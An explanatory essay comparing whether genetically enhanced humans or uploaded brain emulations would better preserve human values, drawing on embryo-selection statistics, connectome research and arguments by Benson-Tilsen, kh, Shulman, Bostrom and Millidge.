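# Value preservation in genetically enhanced humans and uploaded minds

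## What is compared, and what preserving values could mean

Value preservation is the question of whether a person whom technology has made more capable still cares about the things people care about. The question arises especially with two technologies. In one, parents and doctors select or edit an embryo so that the child, an enhanced person, will probably be more intelligent than she would otherwise have been. In the other, engineers scan a particular person's brain in fine detail and run it as software, creating an upload, which many writers call a whole brain emulation. "Values" here means what a person cares about and is moved by, including temperament and concern for others as well as the principles they would state if asked. No enhanced adults or uploads exist yet, so everyone who argues about them relies on indirect evidence, mostly genetic studies of ordinary people, experiments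 on brains and the psychology of how people change.

Much of the interest comes from people who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans in all areas. Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, argues that people alive now cannot work out how to build AGI that leads to a humane future, and that the solution is to create people who can. He wants many of them to be seven standard deviations above average in cognitive ability. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely a trait spreads around its average. It equals 15 points on an IQ scale, so seven SDs above average would be an IQ of 205, if any test could measure one that high. He estimates that such a mind would occur naturally in one person in a trillion, and fewer than a trillion people have ever lived.

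The hopes for uploads are similar. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes two of them. One is that emulation could be another path to very powerful AI, with motives that are easier to trust. The other is that it could multiply trusted human thinking during a dangerous period. Both depend on the emulated mind keeping the motives that made the person trustworthy, even if it becomes much cleverer.

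The memo's author doubts that emulation will arrive in time to matter. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, doubts both routes, because genetic changes take decades to have an effect and partial knowledge of the brain could let someone build AGI before anyone emulates a specific mind. These look like strong objections to the strategy, but they don't settle the question about values, since either technology could still arrive after AGI or with its help. Shulman himself thinks emulation is relatively promising to attempt with early AGI.

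### Choosing or editing an embryo

The genetic route begins with a genome-wide association study (GWAS), in which researchers collect DNA and trait measurements from a very large number of people. For each genetic variant, they test whether carriers of one version differ on average in the trait from carriers of another. For a trait like intelligence, nearly every effect is tiny, so researchers combine them into a polygenic score. They multiply the number of copies of each variant a person carries (0, 1 or 2) by the estimated effect of one copy, then add up the results.

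Such a score can be partly spurious. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early scores picked up variants common in well-off ethnic groups or families, whose good outcomes had social causes. Researchers can check for this by comparing siblings to see whether the one with the higher score also does better. This check matters a great deal for embryo selection because the candidates are all siblings.

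Heritability, which people often misunderstand, is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences between its members. Benson-Tilsen puts it above 70% for IQ, while the embryo-testing company Nucleus Genomics ran subway advertisements that read "IQ is 50% genetic". Neither number means that genes supply a fixed part of any one person's intelligence, and either could be different in a population raised under different conditions.

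The gain from selection depends on the number of embryos and how much their scores differ. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), Nucleus claims an expected gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos in a batch of ten. The top and bottom of ten random draws from a bell curve are about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average, so the claim implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points in predicted IQ among a couple's embryos. Parents who choose the highest-scoring embryo instead of an average one would gain half the gap, about 7 points. With five embryos, they would gain about 5. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated gains of roughly 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five.

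Much larger gains would require changing many variants at once, for instance by editing stem cells or by repeating selection over several laboratory generations of egg- and sperm-like cells. The gain then depends on the correlation between score and trait. Benson-Tilsen starts from a score that explains at least 12% of the variation in IQ, which makes the correlation about 0.35, the square root of 0.12. Raising the score by 10 SDs should then raise IQ by a little over 3 SDs, or about 50 points. That is less than half the gain he is asking for. The estimate also assumes that effects measured in ordinary people keep adding up far outside the ordinary range.

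None of these calculations include character. The Nucleus score predicts performance on a verbal-numerical reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Some of the genetic variants behind the score also affect temperament or mental health (geneticists measure this overlap as a genetic correlation), so parents who select for a high score also select for some of those effects.

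As of late 2026, companies sell embryo selection, while embryo editing is confined to the laboratory. Nucleus markets predictions of intelligence, but the figures come from the company itself. Freedom Bunker reports that the advertising industry's watchdog found the company's evidence insufficient to identify the highest-IQ embryo in a batch, a finding Nucleus said it would appeal. It also reports that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called such screening "nascent and unproven" in December 2025. US law forbids making babies from edited embryos, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), which covers Origin Genomics, a New York company working on inherited disease. The company's founder rejects editing for intelligence, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*. Editing is also still imprecise. Centrum.cz's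 *Vědci opravili gen v lidském embryu* describes an experiment in which scientists changed every copy of one cholesterol gene in some embryos, but also found unintended edits and embryos whose cells did not all carry the same changes.

### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists three requirements for an upload. First, researchers must record the activity of living neurons to learn how each type of cell responds to its inputs. Second, they must map the brain's structure, which destroys the brain with present methods. Technicians chemically fix the tissue after death, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one. Software then traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its errors. The map of connections, called a connectome, would cover some 86 billion neurons for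 a human brain. Third, researchers must turn the map into equations, run them on a computer, and connect the result to a real or simulated body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation, which matches what a system does, from emulation, which does so by reproducing the system's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which might closely imitate the writer's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The distinction matters for values because a diary model could repeat a woman's stated principles perfectly without having any of the motives that made her get up at night for a crying child.

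As of late 2026, the largest completed brain map is of a male fruit fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the map of its complete brain and nerve cord in September, and Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* puts the total at about 166,000 neurons. The largest human sample mapped at the level of single synapses, in the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, is about one cubic millimetre, and experts had fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that human emulation is probably a few decades off. Uploading may take longer still, because an upload has to reproduce a particular person, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* interprets one published forecast, by Schons, as describing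 a generic human brain that cannot learn.

### Four things that might be preserved

People who say that a technology would "keep human values" can mean at least four different things by it.

Preserving values may mean preserving one individual's motives. If Maria loves her brother, resents her boss and can't bear to see animals hurt, her upload should too, in about the same proportions.

Human values may mean the ordinary range of human motives. People vary enormously in kindness, ambition and piety, but the variation follows a familiar pattern, and someone can fit well within it without resembling any particular person. The pattern includes how common each kind of character is. A society in which one person in three felt no remorse would fall outside it, even though remorseless people already exist.

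A third candidate is the human way of forming and revising values. Children become attached to the people who care for them, imitate others, and feel pride and shame. Later they argue, and sometimes regret what they have done. A mind could have ordinary motives but lack this way of forming and revising them. The clearest case is an emulation whose connections never change. It might wake with all of Maria's affections but be unable to learn from how she treated people.

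The last is the set of values people would endorse if they had better information and time to reflect. These can differ a good deal from the values people act on. They are also the hardest to test for, because there is no agreed method for identifying them or for deciding whose reflection should count.

In practice, a mind can satisfy one of the four without satisfying another. The emulation memo considers an upload whose rules for long-term learning are slightly wrong. Its author expects the upload to be coherent and recognisable but to have altered learning, emotional regulation and personality, rather like a person after long exposure to a drug. This would be a fidelity error, a difference from the original caused by faulty scanning, modelling or simulation. Anyone who wanted Maria back would count it as a failure, but someone who only wanted a recognisably human mind might not notice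 anything wrong.

### An original, or only a range

An upload has an original, and an enhanced child does not. Most of what follows about testing either of them depends on this.

Whether an upload has kept a person's values has, in principle, a right answer, because the upload can be compared with that person. Researchers could put the same moral choices to the person before the scan and to the upload afterwards, and friends could say whether the upload seems like her. Zanichelli and colleagues define faithfulness in this way, as how well a model's predictions match a biological reference. The standard is demanding, and an individual upload can fail it.

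It would still be hard to verify that an upload met this standard. The scan destroys the brain, so the comparison has to rely on records and memories from before the scan. The comparison also gets weaker with time, because Maria would have changed over the next ten years if she had lived, and nobody can observe how. Matching behaviour is also weaker evidence than it looks. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected the wiring diagram of a worm to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The combination walked very much like a fly, although nothing in a worm's nervous system evolved to move legs. An upload could likewise act like the original person through an evening's conversation with family without having the same values, especially if engineers had tuned it until its behaviour matched.

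An enhanced child has no earlier self to compare her with. The embryo had no motives, and the embryos her parents passed over were possible siblings, not earlier versions of her. She can only be compared with the range of human character, which is so wide that nearly any single child falls within it. Even if she turns out cold, she is still within that range, because some children whose parents selected nothing are cold too.

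A change of this kind would therefore show up only when groups are compared. If selection lowered average concern for others by a fifth of an SD, the share of people more than two SDs below the old average would rise from about 2.3% to 3.6% on a bell curve, but each of them would individually look like a familiar sort of person. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to test roughly 400 enhanced people and 400 others. The two groups would have to come from similar homes, because parents who pay for intelligence scores are not a random sample of parents.

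So the test for uploads is strict enough that a single case could fail it, while the test for enhanced children is so loose that only a large group could. The looser test doesn't mean enhancement is safer, because an enhanced population's values could drift some way before anyone had grounds for saying they had.

### A cruel man and a kind daughter

Suppose a team uploads a cruel man without error. Judged by his individual motives, the upload is a complete success, because it preserves even his cruelty. He also falls within the human range, though a thousand copies of him would make a very strange population. His way of revising his values survives too, so he can still come to feel ashamed to whatever extent he could before. The upload can be faulted only by the standard of reflection, and even then it depends on whose reflection is used. His victims would not endorse what he cares about.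 He might not either if he thought about it honestly, but a perfect scan doesn't make him do that.

If an enhanced girl grows up kind but rejects her parents' creed, the test of individual motives can't be applied, because there is no original to compare her with. Her parents might use themselves as the original and conclude that the technology failed, but a great many unenhanced children would fail the same comparison. She is plainly within the human range, and if she left the creed after reading, quarrelling and making new friends, she revised her values in the usual human way. The case is harder if the variants that raised her intelligence also dulled a capacity for awe that the creed depends on, though from the outside she might look no different from a girl without this effect. Whether she or her parents hold the values that people would endorse on reflection is a question about the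 creed that genetics can't answer.

Her case also shows a difficulty in the idea of value drift, a change in values that the holders of the earlier values would not endorse. Her parents don't endorse the change in hers, so by their standards she has drifted. By the same reasoning, the abolition of slavery was drift by slaveholders' standards. Anyone who calls a change drift therefore has to explain whose earlier values are the standard and why they should be.

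The test of individual motives is the least useful of the four for comparing the two routes, because only an upload can pass or fail it. Reflection applies to both, but neither a scanner nor a polygenic score is designed to meet it. That leaves the human range and the human way of forming values as the best tests for comparing them. Two people can agree on the facts and still talk past each other if one praises uploads for copying somebody exactly and the other praises enhanced children for growing up as people always have.

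## The case that enhanced people keep human values more reliably

People who think enhancement is the safer route argue mainly that an enhanced child would still be born to parents, grow up in a body and learn right and wrong from other people. The clearest example is Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, which compares brain emulation with genetic changes, brain implants, transplanted neurons and several other methods. It rates the potential for value drift "much higher" for emulation than for the rest. He includes a table of scores but says repeatedly that he made the numbers up, so the ranking is only as credible as the reasons for it.

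His main reason concerns starting points. The other methods take a normal human brain and modify it in some way. Emulation is what he calls a "0-to-1 move", because nothing works until engineers have rebuilt the whole thing. He expects them to copy what they can and fill in the rest by seeing what works. A setting chosen in that way could let the emulation talk fluently and still be wrong about how long a feeling of guilt lasts, and engineers who were tuning it for fluency would have no reason to notice. (He also thinks the structures beneath the cortex, which matter most for values, are harder to model than the cortex itself.)

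### Four advantages of starting with a person

A reader of the overview objected that nobody knows how to raise a mind's intelligence while keeping its preferences fixed, whether the mind is human or AI. Benson-Tilsen replied with four advantages of modifying humans. He was comparing modified humans with an AI built from scratch, so the four advantages may not all apply when the comparison is with an upload.

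Benson-Tilsen begins by noting that the person already has whatever produces human values. He mentions a childhood, a stomach, human sensations, built-in empathy and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions and learn from reward. Nobody has to know how these work to keep them. A couple who pick one embryo out of ten don't understand how a toddler comes to care that another toddler is crying, but their child will probably still care. Benson-Tilsen makes an exception for emulation, and gives this as the reason for its bad rating. That seems a bit hasty. An uploaded woman had a childhood too, and if the scan captured what it left in her brain, she still has the benefit of it. She may have lost her body, along with anything the modellers left out.

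The next advantage is that an enhanced person still has only one brain and one body, which limits what she can do. She has one pair of eyes and hands, one voice and, by his guess, one or one and a half threads of attention. She can adopt better habits of thought, but she can't rewire her own neurons by thinking about them. If her values turn out badly, she can do only limited harm without other people's help. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point about whole societies in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), whose title abbreviates "human intelligence amplification" and "existential risk". He argues that moral majorities usually restrain the people who deviate from them, and that if enhancement is widely available, the majority becomes more capable too.

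Of the four arguments, this one holds most clearly against uploads. An upload can run faster as computers improve, and whoever has the file can make a thousand copies, all with the same fault. But a limit on the damage from bad values is no reason to expect good ones. The argument about majorities depends on wide access, and even that may not be enough. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) lists ways in which Benson-Tilsen's own project might backfire. In one, an early cohort of enhanced people form a close community, share the same blind spots and persuade everyone else to trust them. He doesn't believe everything on the list as stated, but he says some of it gives him pause.

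He also argues that society could regulate the increase in intelligence. With AI, he thinks, nobody knows which change will make a dull system creative without also setting off runaway improvement, whereas adding more intelligence-raising variants should have a more continuous effect. That's plausible, but parents, clinics and governments would all decide separately, and each change would take about twenty years to show its full effect. The advantage of genetic enhancement here is slowness rather than control, because an upload's speed can be set far more precisely. The upload's operator can run it at exactly human speed or stop it, but can also decide at any time to run it a hundred times faster.

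The last advantage is that people can see what happens. Researchers can find out which variants are more common among people without remorse, and parents can then select against them. Benson-Tilsen finds this distasteful and would want it done mildly and with great care, but he also doubts that the existing selection pressures on human character are very good. This is his weakest point in the comparison with uploads. According to his own overview, researchers could read every internal state of an emulation, reproduce its computations and compare two versions that differ in one component, none of which is possible with a child. Genetics does have one advantage here, because very large numbers of people have already lived with the variants in question, while there is no population of uploads to learn from.

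### Similar people, similar values

All this describes what enhancement leaves alone. It doesn't explain why leaving most of a person alone should leave her values alone. The forum author kh supplies an argument for that in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* (2026), written in reply to an essay by Beren Millidge. This note also compares enhanced humans with AI, and applying it to uploads is a further step. For individuals, the argument goes like this:

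1. An entity has values, and they are a roughly smooth function of its make-up.
2. Individual humans who grow up in today's societies have fairly good values.
3. So somewhat modified humans who grow up in somewhat modified societies will still have fairly good values.

kh gives a parallel argument in which humanity as a whole takes the place of the individual.

Most people could probably accept that humans have fairly good values, at least on average. kh supports this with familiar facts, for example that most people think killing and stealing are very bad and wouldn't kill anyone in normal circumstances. A reader who replied to the note thought it would be fine if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the others could deal with them, though 10% would be a bit high. But the familiar facts come from people of roughly equal ability who live under laws they mostly can't evade, so they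 are weaker evidence about someone who knew they could outwit the police.

kh also offers an image. An arrow landed somewhere and fixed the values humans have, and the target of right values is drawn largely around that spot. Shooting a similar arrow in a similar way is therefore a decent strategy for hitting the target again. On this picture an enhanced child doesn't have to work out good values by reasoning, because she will tend to have them if people make her and raise her much as they made and raised everyone else. The image suits anyone who wants to preserve the human range, or the human way of forming values. It's less help to someone who wants the values people would endorse on reflection, since they might reflect and wish the arrow had landed elsewhere. kh's answer is that reflection and gradual self-improvement track humanity's correct values fairly well, and that the biological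 path would consist largely of those.

### What could make values jump

The argument depends on how steeply a person's values change as her make-up changes, as well as on whether they change smoothly. Suppose that changing her make-up by an amount *d* never changes her values by more than *L* × *d*, where *L* is a fixed number (mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity). Modest modifications are safe if *L* is small, but if *L* is enormous, one could turn a kind person into a cruel one, even though the function from make-up to values is still continuous. kh calls this function "kinda-smooth" without estimating how steep it is, and nobody else has a good estimate either.

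Ordinary human variety is the best evidence that values don't change very sharply as genes change. Two unrelated people differ at millions of places in their genomes, yet usually both love their children, resent insults and want others to think well of them. Benson-Tilsen roughly guesses that genetic enhancement would be comparable to changing thousands of places. Nearly every variant involved has a tiny effect, so no single one is likely to make a kind child cruel.

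Counting variants is a misleading way to measure how different two people are, though. The differences between two strangers are mostly random with respect to any one trait, so their effects largely cancel out. Selection for intelligence favors variants that push in the same direction, so their effects add up. If hundreds of the variants that raise test scores also made time with other people slightly less rewarding, they could change a child's sociability more than a million random differences would.

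The premise would also fail if a trait had a threshold effect. The trait could rise steadily with no effect on what a person cares about until it passed a certain level, at which point she would become psychotic and believe her sister was poisoning her. Her feelings about her sister would change greatly, even though her genome might differ only slightly from that of someone who stays well.

Growing up could also magnify a small change in a drive. A girl who enjoys other children's company 5% less than she otherwise would might play with them slightly less at four. By nine she might have fewer friends, and so less practice at making up after quarrels, and by twenty she may find most people tiresome. Or her mother might notice and invite the neighbours round every Saturday, so that the change has little lasting effect. kh's conclusion allows for this kind of correction by mentioning the society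 as well as the person. But one worry in *HIA and X-risk part 2* is that society would be worse at correcting enhanced people, because it would be less able to instil values in them, catch them lying or live up to their standards.

Values can also drift when a person's make-up stays the same. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *value drift threat models* argues that a rapid and permanent change of environment is enough to cause this, because people then have to extend their values to strange situations. If so, this is a problem for both genetic enhancement and uploading, but probably a bigger one for an upload who wakes without a body than for an enhanced child who has never known any other life.

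### Whether an upload is the more similar mind

By kh's own premise, a perfectly accurate upload should preserve values better than an enhanced child. If values depend on make-up, and make-up means the way the parts of a mind affect one another, then the upload has the same make-up as the original and her values haven't changed at all, while the child's make-up differs to some degree from everyone else's.

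kh also gives an analogy in which Maria has to replace herself with something more intelligent. She could choose herself after a linear algebra course, herself after gene therapy on one variant, or a novel mind created from scratch by training. kh thinks the novel mind would be a massively worse choice, at least while people understand minds so poorly. An accurate upload of Maria has much more in common with the Maria who took the course than an enhanced child does, since the child is a new person. kh's argument avoids this problem by treating humanity, which continues by having children, as the agent that improves itself. Even so, kh tells a reader that a society of uploaded humans "would still be cool".

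Another reader proposed a middle option of handing the future to about ten clones of themselves, enhanced by two to four SDs. Each clone would have different variants edited, so that they wouldn't all go wrong in the same direction. The reader would then be an original of sorts for the enhanced children, although a clone shares the reader's genome but not the reader's upbringing.

The case for enhancement therefore depends on uploads being inaccurate, which is reasonable to expect. The differences between people have already been through human development billions of times, and the result is nearly always recognisably human. Uploading errors have no such history, and if modellers get one type of cell slightly wrong, the mistake affects every cell of that type and could push the mind in a direction in which no human has ever varied. Anyone who doubts that engineers will get all the relevant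 details right has a good reason to prefer the enhanced child, whose differences are at least of a familiar kind.

The comparison should also be between minds of equal ability. An accurate upload is exactly as clever as the original. Geneticists can copy variants that are already more common in clever people, but according to the overview, engineers would have to work out for themselves what makes an emulated brain smarter. They could run the upload faster without changing its make-up, but if they rewired it to give it an enhanced person's insight, it would no longer exactly match anyone's mind.

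### Why the argument favours small gains

kh's conclusion is about "somewhat modified" people, and today's embryo selection easily fits that description. All ten embryos in a batch were possible children of their parents, so choosing one of them gives a child whom the couple might have had anyway. By the seller's own figures, the gain over an average embryo is about 7 IQ points. Even a weak smoothness premise permits that. Editing hundreds of variants in one embryo is another matter, because it could produce a genome that no couple would ever have had by chance.

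Benson-Tilsen wants far more than 7 points, but he would stop near seven SDs. In the overview, he argues that changing the process that creates humans carries many risks, so going further would be an unnecessary risk. In discussion with readers, he added that people at six SDs already exist, and that it would be surprising if human development couldn't stretch a bit beyond them. He expects people at fifteen SDs to be more like the mice a reader had told him about, which had extra neurons, disordered brains and unusually aggressive behaviour.

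He compares a person's intelligence to the number of heads in 10,000 fair coin tosses, where some tosses represent genetic factors and others environmental ones. The average is 5,000 heads and the standard deviation is 50, so seven standard deviations above average is 5,350. He thinks it would be strange if people with 5,250 or 5,300 heads were fine while people with 5,350 had major psychological problems.

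The example makes the step look smaller than it is. A natural genius with 5,300 heads has been lucky with both genetic and environmental coins. If 7,000 of the coins are genetic, which is roughly what Benson-Tilsen's heritability figure implies, then on average about 210 of her 300 extra heads are genetic and 90 are environmental. Engineers can turn over only the genetic coins, so to give a child an expected total of 5,350, they need 350 extra genetic heads, two-thirds more than the genius has. It's also a guess that people at six SDs are fine. About one person in a billion is at that level, so about eight should be alive today, and nobody has studied their characters as a group.

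kh thinks biology itself would hold people back for a while, since brains are hard to enlarge and the gene pool contains a limited stock of intelligence-raising variants. In the coin example, though, that limit is very distant. Turning every genetic coin to heads would add 3,500 heads, or 70 SDs. The example would surely stop being realistic long before then, but it suggests that a shortage of variants wouldn't stop anyone at seven. Somebody would have to decide to stop.

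Large gains in intelligence raise a further problem even if values don't change. *HIA and X-risk part 2* asks the reader to imagine a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. She wouldn't do much harm if she also had an adult's self-control, but without it the result would be disastrous. Raising intelligence without raising wisdom might be similar. The mismatch would hardly be noticeable after a gain of 7 points, but after the 105 points Benson-Tilsen hopes for, ordinary good will and self-control might not be enough. The argument from similarity is also weakest for gains that large.

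## The case that uploads keep human values more reliably

The case for uploads starts from the fact that an upload begins as a copy of an adult. By the time technicians scan a woman of sixty, her genes, parents, schools, friends and luck have made her who she is, and an accurate scan captures their combined effect. An enhanced child has a new genome, made from a random half of each parent's, and then has a different childhood from theirs.

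An adult considered for uploading also has a record of past conduct. An organisation could call for volunteers and select those who have kept promises when it was against their own interests, or who have been good to people who could do nothing for them. A couple with ten embryos must rely on predictions from DNA and can choose only among their own possible children. The organisation could choose from everyone who volunteered and reject nearly all of them, because operators can copy an upload as often as they like.

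A person's record of good behavior can be misleading, since some people behave well because they have never had much to gain by behaving badly. The first volunteers might be dying or unusually fond of risk, because the scan destroys the brain. Someone would also have to decide what counts as decency. Still, sixty years of evidence about a person is a lot, and an embryo has no such record.

### If it works at all

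In early online debates about AI, some people also defended uploads by arguing that emulation is more or less all-or-nothing. The designers of an AI built from scratch can cut corners on its motives and still get a very capable system. The makers of an upload have less room to do that because they are copying a single brain, in which many of the same cells and chemicals contribute to both reasoning and caring. A copy good enough to hold a conversation and do a day's work should also want roughly what the original wants, and most bad copies wouldn't work at all. People who made this argument accepted that an upload might have something like brain damage, but they expected this to do less harm than cutting corners on an AI.

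The argument depends on an unstated assumption that errors which leave an upload's abilities intact also leave its motives intact. Suppose engineers build 100 versions of an upload, of which 10 work and 30 have seriously altered motives. If the same errors cause both problems, all 30 may be among the failures, and people could trust the 10 that work. If the errors are unrelated, about 3 of the 10 will have altered motives, the same proportion as in the whole batch. Knowing that an upload works would then give no evidence about whether its motives had changed.

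The premise is plausible for some errors. A wrong model of how connections between neurons strengthen would probably damage memory, planning and affection alike, and engineers would be unlikely to miss it. But some living people are intelligent and feel little remorse. A commenter in *Superintelligence 14 motivation selection methods*, an online discussion, points out that brain injuries can change a person's character dramatically. Some patients with damage to the front of the brain still do well on intelligence tests. The premise therefore can't be true of every error, and how often it fails depends on which parts of the brain an emulation gets wrong.

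The all-or-nothing argument also depends on what it means for an upload to "work". The forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* defines an emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a human", even over long timescales. Such an upload would have roughly human motives almost by definition, though they might not be the original person's. A company that wanted software engineers would probably settle for an upload that wrote good code, even if it no longer loved anybody. The argument is convincing under the strict standard but much weaker under the commercial one, which engineers will probably reach first.

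Defenders of this argument were also comparing uploads with AI. Uploads have less of an advantage over an enhanced child, because nobody designs her motives separately from her intelligence either.

### Human motives by default

Many people who write about uploads expect them to inherit human motives, but the best-known writers qualify the claim. One of the plainest statements of this view, a 2011 message in the mailing-list thread *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, describes emulations as having human-like motivations and interests "as default". It also calls human motivation messy and unreliable, though at least fairly well known.

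The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more cautious in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He considers what to do if neither ordinary people nor the AI systems they can safely use can work out how to make superintelligent AI safe. One option is enhanced human labour, which he says "might give you human-like values by default". Researchers would first have to learn how to give an AI such values. His term covers biological enhancement as well as uploading, so this remark supports both equally. He singles out uploading for a different reason. It's the only form of enhanced labour he knows of that escapes biology's limits on speed and numbers.

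The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, accepts that a sufficiently accurate process could in principle keep all of a person's beliefs, desires and personality. But he thinks it likely that a cruder process would come first and produce a "distorted human-ish mind". This challenges the all-or-nothing argument, since such a mind would still work, though imperfectly. He also suggests that the most attractive path to machine superintelligence may be to enhance human biology first, for instance through genetic engineering, because more competent people would manage the transition better. He doesn't say that enhanced people's values would be safer than an upload's.

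In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) says it would be reassuring if the first widely deployed emulations were mentally stable, loyal and humane. The title allows for emulations that are capable enough to be useful but not trustworthy. His *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes pressures that, even if emulations are accurate, would favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In his comment on *We have to Upgrade*, he imagines people gradually enhancing emulations into "superintelligent human-derived minds". Such minds could have lost most of what the original humans cared about.

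The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed account of a society of uploads in his book *The Age of Em*. He assumes that uploads would have recognisably human feelings and personalities. He also expects most of them to be copies of a few very productive people, so their mix of personalities would be unlike that of any human population.

These writers agree that uploads would probably start with human motives, but their agreement is weak evidence because it rests on the idea that a copy resembles the original. They disagree mainly about how good the first copies will be.

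### The same motives in someone else

An upload could keep its original's motives exactly even if it weren't the same person or didn't feel anything. People often object to uploading for one of those two reasons.

The philosopher David Chalmers treats the two worries separately in his work on uploading. On consciousness, he imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. Her behaviour would stay the same, so she would still say that the sunset looked red. Chalmers finds it implausible that her experience could fade while she reasoned normally and never noticed, and concludes that an accurate upload would probably be conscious. Others think consciousness depends on living tissue, in which case even a perfect simulation might feel nothing.

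He is less sure whether an upload would be the same person as the original. If a scan left Maria alive, most people would say the upload was somebody else, and it's hard to see how killing her would make the upload her. But if she replaced her neurons gradually over several years, most people would say she had survived, and replacing them all at once seems to differ only in speed.

Suppose the upload is conscious but is a different person from Maria. Then Maria is dead, which is a terrible loss to her and perhaps to her brother, although the upload loves him just as much and still calls him on Sundays. Even so, the technology has preserved her values, because the upload has the same motives she had.

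More would be lost if the upload weren't conscious. It would still ring Maria's brother, because the same causes would produce the same actions, but it wouldn't feel fond of him. People who depended on Maria's kindness would be as safe as before. Anyone who thinks that caring requires feeling, though, would say that the upload has no values, only behaviour that matches hers. That might not matter much to people who want a few trustworthy uploads to help them through a dangerous period, but it would matter a great deal to people who hope that uploads will be humanity's descendants, because a civilisation of unconscious uploads could behave decently for ever without anyone enjoying it.

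Doubts about identity could also change what an upload does. Many of Maria's motives concern her own brother, debts and promises. If her upload decides that it is only a copy, it may conclude that it never made those promises. It could then break them even though it cares as much as she did about keeping its own word.

An enhanced child raises neither difficulty. She is as conscious as other children, and nobody thinks she is the same person as one of her parents. This is an advantage of genetic enhancement for people who are unsure whether software can feel, regardless of how well they think enhancement preserves motives.

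### A judge and her genome

Imagine a 60-year-old judge whom lawyers on every side trust to be fair. One team offers to upload her. Another offers to raise a child from her genome, edited for higher intelligence. To give the second team the best chance of preserving her values, suppose the child is otherwise her clone and the edits don't affect character.

The clone would inherit much less of the judge's fairness than one might expect. In conversation notes published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2016), Shulman suggests that evolution adjusts small settings, such as how strongly someone responds to a smile, and doesn't directly encode whole systems of values. The clone might inherit the judge's patience through her DNA, but the judge learned to respect the presumption of innocence in law school and over thirty years in court.

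To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that fairness follows a bell curve, that the judge is two SDs above average, and that 40% of the variation between people is genetic (an illustrative figure). Clones raised in unrelated homes would average 0.8 SDs above the mean, 40% of the judge's lead. With an SD of about 0.92 among the clones, roughly one in ten would be at least as fair as the judge, and one in five would be less fair than the average person. An ordinary child of the judge and an average father would have about a one in twenty chance of being at least as fair as her and a one in three chance of being below average.

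A perfect upload would be exactly as fair as she is, and an imperfect one might still do better than the clone. If errors were as likely to make the upload fairer as less fair, their standard deviation would have to be about 2.3 times that of fairness in the human population before the upload was as likely as the clone to end up below average. This is probably the strongest argument for uploads, because they could be quite inaccurate and still preserve one person's character better than her genes do.

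The calculation understates one risk of uploading. Damage to a delicate system usually makes it worse, and every copy would share the same fault. If the fault made her uploads two standard deviations less fair than she is, they would all be only average.

Her colleagues could look for such a fault. Before the scan, they could ask her to rejudge 200 cases that she had decided years earlier and forgotten. Suppose she agreed with herself 90% of the time. An upload just as consistent with her earlier rulings would usually score between about 86% and 94% on another 200 cases of the same kind, so a score of 80% would be a clear warning. A good score would be less conclusive, since the upload might know what a fair judge would decide and no longer care about being one.

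The clone has advantages too. If the genetic changes work, she will be cleverer than the judge or an accurate upload of the judge. She won't inherit the prejudices the judge has picked up over sixty years. By forty she will also have a record of her own, so a society willing to wait could choose its most trusted people from enhanced adults, just as the first team chose the judge. The known-adult argument is strongest against giving power to enhanced people before anyone knows what they are like.

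The judge's own record also has limits. She earned it while she worked under an appeal court, had colleagues nearby and had a body that got tired. It is good evidence of how her upload would behave in similar conditions, but much weaker evidence of how copies of her would behave if they ran far faster or if engineers had rewired them.

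## The case that neither route keeps human values by default

The cases for enhancement and for uploading both rest on the assumption that human values are good enough to pass on. They differ over which technology would pass them on with less damage. In a November 2025 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes that assumption as it applies to enhanced people. He argues that they would be harder to align than AI, where being aligned means reliably wanting what is good for everyone else.

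He imagines a much larger project than a couple choosing among ten embryos. Laboratories would make eggs and sperm from other cells, select among or edit millions of embryos, and grow the best in artificial wombs. He guesses, very roughly, that each child would cost $100,000. A trillion dollars, about what he thinks companies spend on AI data centres, would then pay for ten million children a year. He expects the technology to take 15 to 30 years and the children another 20 to grow up. Science and the economy would then depend on them, and everyone else would have to live with whatever values they turned out to have.

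### Ordinary selfishness with more power

Millidge starts with facts few would dispute. People want to survive, and they want pleasure, status and power, often at others' expense. Clever people without a conscience can plan a betrayal for years, and ordinary people sometimes do too. A boy can give his teachers the answers they want without believing them, and nobody can read his thoughts to check. People who gain great wealth or power also tend to behave worse over time.

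None of this shows that enhancement would change anybody's values. Selfishness and scheming are well within the human range, so if any values in that range count as human, enhanced people with the usual amount of both would have kept human values. Millidge uses a narrower standard, because he thinks that when people talk about giving AI human values, they mean the principles humans state and admire, not the desires they struggle against. Most living people fall short of that standard too. His point about selfishness is a warning that ordinary human values may not be good enough in people whom nobody can restrain.

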